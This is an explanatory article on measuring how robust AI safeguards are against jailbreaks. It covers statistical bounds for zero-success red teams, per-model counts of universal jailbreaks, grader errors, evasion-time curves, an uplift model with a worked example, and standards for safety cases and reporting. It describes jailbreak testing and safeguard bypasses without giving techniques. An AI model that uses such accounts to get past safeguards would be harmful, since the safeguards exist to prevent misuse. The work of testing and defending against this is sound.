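When an event never occurs in a sample of more than 30 people, dividing three by the sample size gives an approximate upper limit on its true rate, according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*. The paper also recommends that readers of a "no adverse effects" claim ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to a red team's grading, sample size and hours of testing.

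Testers are rarely independent. They read the same forums, start with the same published tricks and often share leads, as the invented team's bonus encourages them to do. If the 50 testers worked in five groups of ten, with everyone in a group trying the same ideas, the developer would in effect have five testers and a bound of 45 per cent.

They also differ in skill. The bound still holds for the testers' own average, but it doesn't cover attackers who are better than the testers. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, show how much skill can matter. In July 2026 their organisation, FAR.AI, tested four leading models with combinations of known jailbreak techniques. Software assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests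 in any one of five domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8 per cent of the random combinations were universal, compared with 46 per cent of the expert's. A bound based on weak attackers would have been badly wrong for the expert.

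The zero results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence about this kind of attack. Because software drew the 1,000 combinations at random, they are closer to independent samples than human testers' attempts are, and the upper bound on the share that are universal is about 0.3 per cent. But there are over 100 million possible combinations, so even 0.3 per cent would be some 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, as a persistent human attacker's would.

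Timm and colleagues use the absence of successes to estimate the cost of an attack. They calculate with 95 per cent confidence that an attacker with their tools would spend at least $14,200 on average to find a universal jailbreak in a given domain, if one exists. They present this figure as the minimum an attacker would have to spend, but a lucky attacker could spend less.

The researchers also allow for near-duplicates among the successes. Ten working jailbreaks that are small variations on one technique leave a model less exposed than ten unrelated ones would. They therefore measure how many techniques each pair of attacks shares and use the overlap to calculate an effective number of distinct successes. A developer could analyze bounty reports the same way.

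The grader can also produce a false zero. People checked a sample of 600 responses and found that FAR.AI's automated grader had missed about 24 per cent of the real successes, and a third of those in biology. If it missed them evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent needed to count. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, and that result could be a false zero. However, the grader did recognise ten biology jailbreaks that the expert found for the older Grok 4.3.

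### What one success proves

A single success proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, but it doesn't show how many people could do it. If one of 50 independent testers succeeds, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 9.1 per cent.

The time taken to find a jailbreak is just as uncertain. Suppose one tester working alone finds a jailbreak after 30 hours, and the chance of finding it is the same in every hour. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the average time among equally skilled testers would then run from 10 to 585 hours. A developer that reports "30 hours" as the strength of its safeguards is relying on a single result that could easily have been much shorter or longer.

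These rates matter less once somebody publishes the method. A success is therefore strong evidence that somebody can get through, but weak evidence about how long the next person would need without help.

How broadly a successful attack works also matters. Before launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had government, outside and internal teams attack its safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and said that none had found a universal jailbreak. That is compatible with the reportedly narrow bypass by Amazon researchers, since a method can work on a few requests without working on nearly all of them. The bypass still led to a US government export-control order that applied to foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone from 12 June until 1 July.

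A success also doesn't show that the answers would help anyone cause harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) objects that red-team exercises usually stop when harmful content appears, and that reports rarely compare the results with what a motivated person could do using a search engine. The paper recommends experiments in which some people do a task without AI, others do it with AI, and the AI attempts it alone. The uplift ratio is the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it.

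Such experiments can also find no significant effect. If one of 20 people succeeds without AI and three of 20 succeed with it, the difference isn't statistically significant, even though three times as many people succeeded with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues say researchers shouldn't report this as evidence of safety, and should instead set the largest tolerable effect in advance and show that the data rule out anything larger.

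*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the most advanced models keep their abilities when jailbroken. Some jailbreaks have reduced a model's abilities, but developers now have less reason to hope that a jailbroken model will give poor answers. They should probably assume that someone who defeats the safeguards gets something close to the pre-mitigation model.

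### Turning hours into a curve

A pass-or-fail result leaves out much of what a red team learns. Clymer and colleagues keep more of it by plotting the number of requests each tester gets answered against the time spent evading safeguards. A hypothetical tester's curve stays near zero for 30 hours and then jumps to 34 requests. A tester who found a new trick for each request would have a steadily rising curve. Both might end with 34 answers, but the first curve shows safeguards that fail all at once.

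The developer keeps testers' accounts open during the main test so that bans don't interrupt the search. Each time the system would have banned a tester, it notifies them and adds a penalty to their recorded time to account for the time they would have lost. This gives testers a reason to avoid behaviour that would get a real attacker banned.

A second red team finds out how large the penalty should be by trying to get round the customer identity checks and open new accounts. Experts then adjust the penalty for illegal methods that the team can't try. The developer needs to run this test only once for each set of checks. In the invented exercise, each of the nine bans adds nine hours, which moves the jump in the curve from 30 hours to 111.

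A test that leaves out the developer's repairs can overstate what a real attacker could do. In the paper's example, the developer retrains its safeguards every day against newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get the whole request set answered in one afternoon, before any repair. A real attacker may have time to act on only two or three answers a day, and the jailbreak would stop working by the next morning. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer run a repair after each day or after a tester gets a few requests answered, whichever comes first. This makes the test more realistic only if the developer would notice the jailbreak in real use, since an attacker who never triggers a classifier could keep using it for months.

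Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested, which is the least certain step. If every curve is flat for 100 hours, the data fit both safeguards that fail at hour 101 and safeguards that last a year. Clymer and colleagues prefer to keep testing throughout the model's life, perhaps through a bounty, so that the developer extrapolates less.

### The uplift model

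A developer still has to decide whether an evasion time of 111 hours is enough. Clymer and colleagues address this with an uplift model, which converts evasion time into expected harm.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts, here per year | Experts' estimate |
| D | Expected damage from each successful attempt | Experts' estimate |
| T | Time an attacker spends on an attempt, which varies from person to person | Experts' estimate |
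| f_T(t) | Probability density of T, or how common each length of attempt is | Experts' estimate |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the AI model | Experts' estimate |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the pre-mitigation model | Experts, using capability tests |
| p_post(t) | The same chance with the protected model | Calculated |
| r | Number of requests answered so far | Any number the attacker might reach |
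| Q | Requests an attacker makes per day with the pre-mitigation model | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | The red team's curves |

The risk R in each situation is the number of attempts multiplied by the damage from a success and the average chance of success:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral runs over every possible length of attempt, from zero upwards. By the paper's definitions, p is p_none when there is no AI model, p_pre for the unprotected model and p_post for the protected one. Uplift, written U, is the extra risk that the protected model adds:

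U = R_post − R_none

The red team's result enters through one equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, an attacker needs r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards, the same attacker needs E(r) more days to get the same answers, and then has the same chance of success. In this model, safeguards only delay answers and never make them worse. They reduce harm because some attackers give up before getting the answers.

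### A worked case

In a hypothetical example, attackers make ten attempts a year. Each attacker works for 14 days plus an exponentially distributed period with a mean of 30 days, and makes two requests a day. Attackers have no chance of success until they have answers to 40 requests, and a 10 per cent chance after that.

With the unprotected model, attackers reach this point on day 20. The red team's curves suggest that evading the safeguards takes 60 days, so with the protected model they reach it on day 80. Without AI they need 100 days to learn the same things from other sources.

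The share of attackers still working on day x is e^(−(x − 14)/30). If nobody gives up, ten attempts a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, produce one expected success, so the expected number of successes a year equals this share. The table leaves out D and gives uplift as extra successes a year.

| Situation | Day attackers have what they need | Expected successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
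| No AI | 100 | 0.057 | None |
| Unprotected model | 20 | 0.819 | 0.762 |
| Protected model, 60 days' evasion | 80 | 0.111 | 0.054 |
| Protected model, 15 days' evasion | 35 | 0.497 | 0.440 |

On the reported figures, the safeguards cut uplift by 93 per cent, from 0.762 to 0.054. If the red team was poorly motivated and the true evasion time is 15 days (last row), real uplift is 0.440, about eight times the reported figure, and the safeguards remove only 42 per cent of the unprotected model's uplift.

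A developer could easily make this mistake. The hypothetical tester's 111 hours come to about 14 eight-hour days. A team on a fixed fee that stopped after ten hours would have found nothing, and the developer might have extrapolated its flat curves to 60 days.

An error in the other direction would do less damage. If the true evasion time were 80 days, attackers using the model would need the same 100 days as those without it. Uplift would be zero, and the developer would have overestimated it by only 0.054.

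In the weak red team's results, the protected model appears to double the number of successes, when it actually multiplies it by almost nine. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect a study should be able to detect, so the weak red team would have missed an effect large enough to cause concern.

Averages can mislead too. Suppose one attacker in ten finds a working jailbreak on a forum on the first day, while the others need 60 days. The average evasion time is 54 days, for which the model gives an uplift of 0.078. Calculating the two groups separately gives 0.125. The quick minority contributes most of the extra risk, so a developer needs the whole spread of evasion times, including those of attackers who copy others' work.

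### Assumptions and guessed inputs

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model:

1. Novices can succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. The number of attempts each year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.
5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected model.
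6. They aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

According to the paper, some of these assumptions are false, but a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing values that overstate the risk. It is easier to set a high number of requests per day than to choose a safe value for the number of attempts, because a capable AI model may attract people who would never have tried without it. The fifth assumption can also hide risk, since an attacker who can't get one answer from the model may look it up elsewhere and save the evasion time.

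Most of the inputs are experts' guesses, and modest changes to them noticeably change the result in the worked case. If attackers are more patient and work for 60 days on average after the first 14, the reported uplift rises from 0.054 to 0.094. If learning the same things without AI takes 200 days instead of 100, the uplift rises to 0.109. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the uplift.

Capability tests should help experts make better guesses, but they are an unreliable basis for them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly reached the top scores on the most common public biology benchmarks, but that it was hard to say what this meant for real danger. Companies often revealed little about how they ran their other tests.

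Experience won't correct the guesses quickly either. If evasion takes 60 days, the chance of a year without a success is about 90 per cent, and if it takes 15 days, the chance is 61 per cent. A first year without a success therefore barely distinguishes a good estimate from one that is wrong by a factor of eight.

Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That seems right for comparing options, such as spending money on stronger classifiers or on stricter identity checks. The developer shouldn't treat 0.054 as a measurement, and a decision that would change if the figure were 0.2 needs better evidence.

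The method is also poorly suited to harms that need few requests. Somebody who wants an illegal image needs one answer and can do the harm within minutes, so delay hardly matters and the developer has no time to respond. Clymer and colleagues leave these threats as an open problem.

### When the safeguards fail suddenly

A universal jailbreak that anyone can copy reduces E(r) to almost zero. In the worked example, uplift would eventually return to 0.762 a year, 14 times the reported figure.

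If safeguards failed, risk wouldn't reach its full level at once, because attackers would still need time to use the model's answers. Clymer and colleagues simulate attempts that start at random times, with safeguards that stop working on a chosen day. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress and continue at the speed the unprotected model allows. The researchers run the simulation many times and record how the success rate climbs. With their example inputs, risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, so a developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would act in time.

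The worked case leaves less time to respond. Attempts last 44 days on average, so with ten a year, about one is usually under way. If a universal jailbreak appeared, whoever was making an attempt could get all 40 answers within 20 days, and a repair after a month would be too late. A developer should base its response time on the threat it faces, and practise restricting access before it has to.

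### Building a safety case

The developer uses the uplift model to produce a number and a safety case to justify it. The main claim in Clymer and colleagues' example is that the AI model doesn't raise the risk of a class of harms above a set limit. Three claims support this: the model could raise risk that far only by helping novices along one known route, the developer's tests and promised responses keep that risk below the limit, and the safeguards will stay in place.

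The second claim depends on many smaller ones. The requests must represent what attackers would ask, the tested safeguards must be no stronger than those in use, and the testers must be more competent than the average novice, with enough resources and a good reason to try. The developer must also have estimated cautiously how much bans would hinder attackers. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. In the case of the unmotivated team, one false claim about testers' effort made the estimate wrong by a factor of eight.

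The example has 11 claims at its lowest level. If each were 95 per cent likely to be true and they were independent, the chance that all were true would be about 57 per cent. One false claim needn't push the risk over the limit if the other estimates are cautious enough. But several of the claims are supported only by "expert assessment", so a reviewer would need to know who the experts were and how far they disagreed.

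Developers' early published evidence fell short of this standard. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critic's survey of four companies, judged that OpenAI and Anthropic had given decent evidence that their safeguards against biological misuse were robust, but not a full and valid safety case. It found almost no information about safeguards in Google DeepMind's report.

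A developer may not need this method. The AI Security Institute notes that a developer could instead show that the model isn't capable enough to add unacceptable risk even without safeguards, or help society withstand misuse, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. In the uplift model, stronger infrastructure would reduce the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage if it does, but wouldn't change evasion time.

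### Testing again after release

A red-team result describes one version of a system at one time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists changes that should prompt new testing, including major updates to the model, new tools such as web search, support for longer inputs, and a fine-tuning service for customers. It also lists outside events, such as the discovery of a new way to get round safeguards or the release of software that lets a model do more.

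An ordinary update can make safeguards worse. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5. The newer model resisted all ten universal biology jailbreaks that an expert had found for the older one, but in each of the other four domains the researchers found about as many universal jailbreaks as before, or more. A developer that retested only biology would have seen an improvement and missed the lack of progress in the other domains.

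If a developer tests its safeguards only every three months and they fail at a random time between tests, they will have been broken for about 45 days on average when the next test begins. Clymer and colleagues would therefore let a red team keep working while the model is in public use, give it months to search, and allow it to look for jailbreaks online or buy them, as a novice might.

A retest that finds no weakness needs the same caution as a first test that finds none. Suppose the invented developer repairs its safeguards, and four new testers then use all 400 hours without success. If the chance of finding a weakness is the same in every hour, the average time to find one is at least 133 hours, with 95 per cent confidence, which is a clear improvement on 30 hours. But if the average were 133 hours, about 140 of 1,000 equally skilled people would still find a way through after spending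 20 hours each on the released model.

### A common standard for reporting

Outsiders can compare results only if developers report the same things. In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed a way to do this. Its paper, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, makes seven recommendations under four principles. It has not gone through formal peer review.

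The first principle is comparability across companies. Developers would report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk and how often their safeguards refuse harmless requests. They would also report, in a standard form, how easily people can get past the safeguards and how the model performs when they do. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark that could supply some of the benchmark and refusal results, since it checks whether models refuse dangerous biology requests while still answering safe ones. The results on getting past safeguards are also needed because a benchmark doesn't show how the safeguards stand up to someone who keeps trying.

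Second, developers would report on each major way they offer a model, because its safeguards may differ by platform or customer. They could no longer use a good result for their own app as evidence about an untested version sold through a partner.

Under the third principle, developers would explain how their safeguard requirements tighten as a model gives more biological uplift, even within the same broad capability tier, and report how they reassess safeguards after new findings. Under the last principle, they would give vetted researchers access to more capable versions, with extra oversight wherever they relaxed the safeguards.

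The proposal has a precedent in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which gives developers a three-page template for reporting tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology. Reporting on safeguards is harder to standardise because a benchmark score depends mainly on the model and the questions, while an evasion time also depends on the testers' skill, pay and access. Two companies could each report an evasion time of 100 hours, one after paying experts a large bonus and the other after hiring beginners at a flat rate. The standard form would need to include those conditions to make the results comparable.

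The centre also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine results from across the whole system, including access controls and monitoring after release, to judge whether the safeguards are adequate against different threat actors. A single level would be easy for a regulator or customer to use. But if the level were an average, excellent refusals could hide weak account checks, which an attacker would target. The level should probably depend on the easiest route a red team found past the safeguards.
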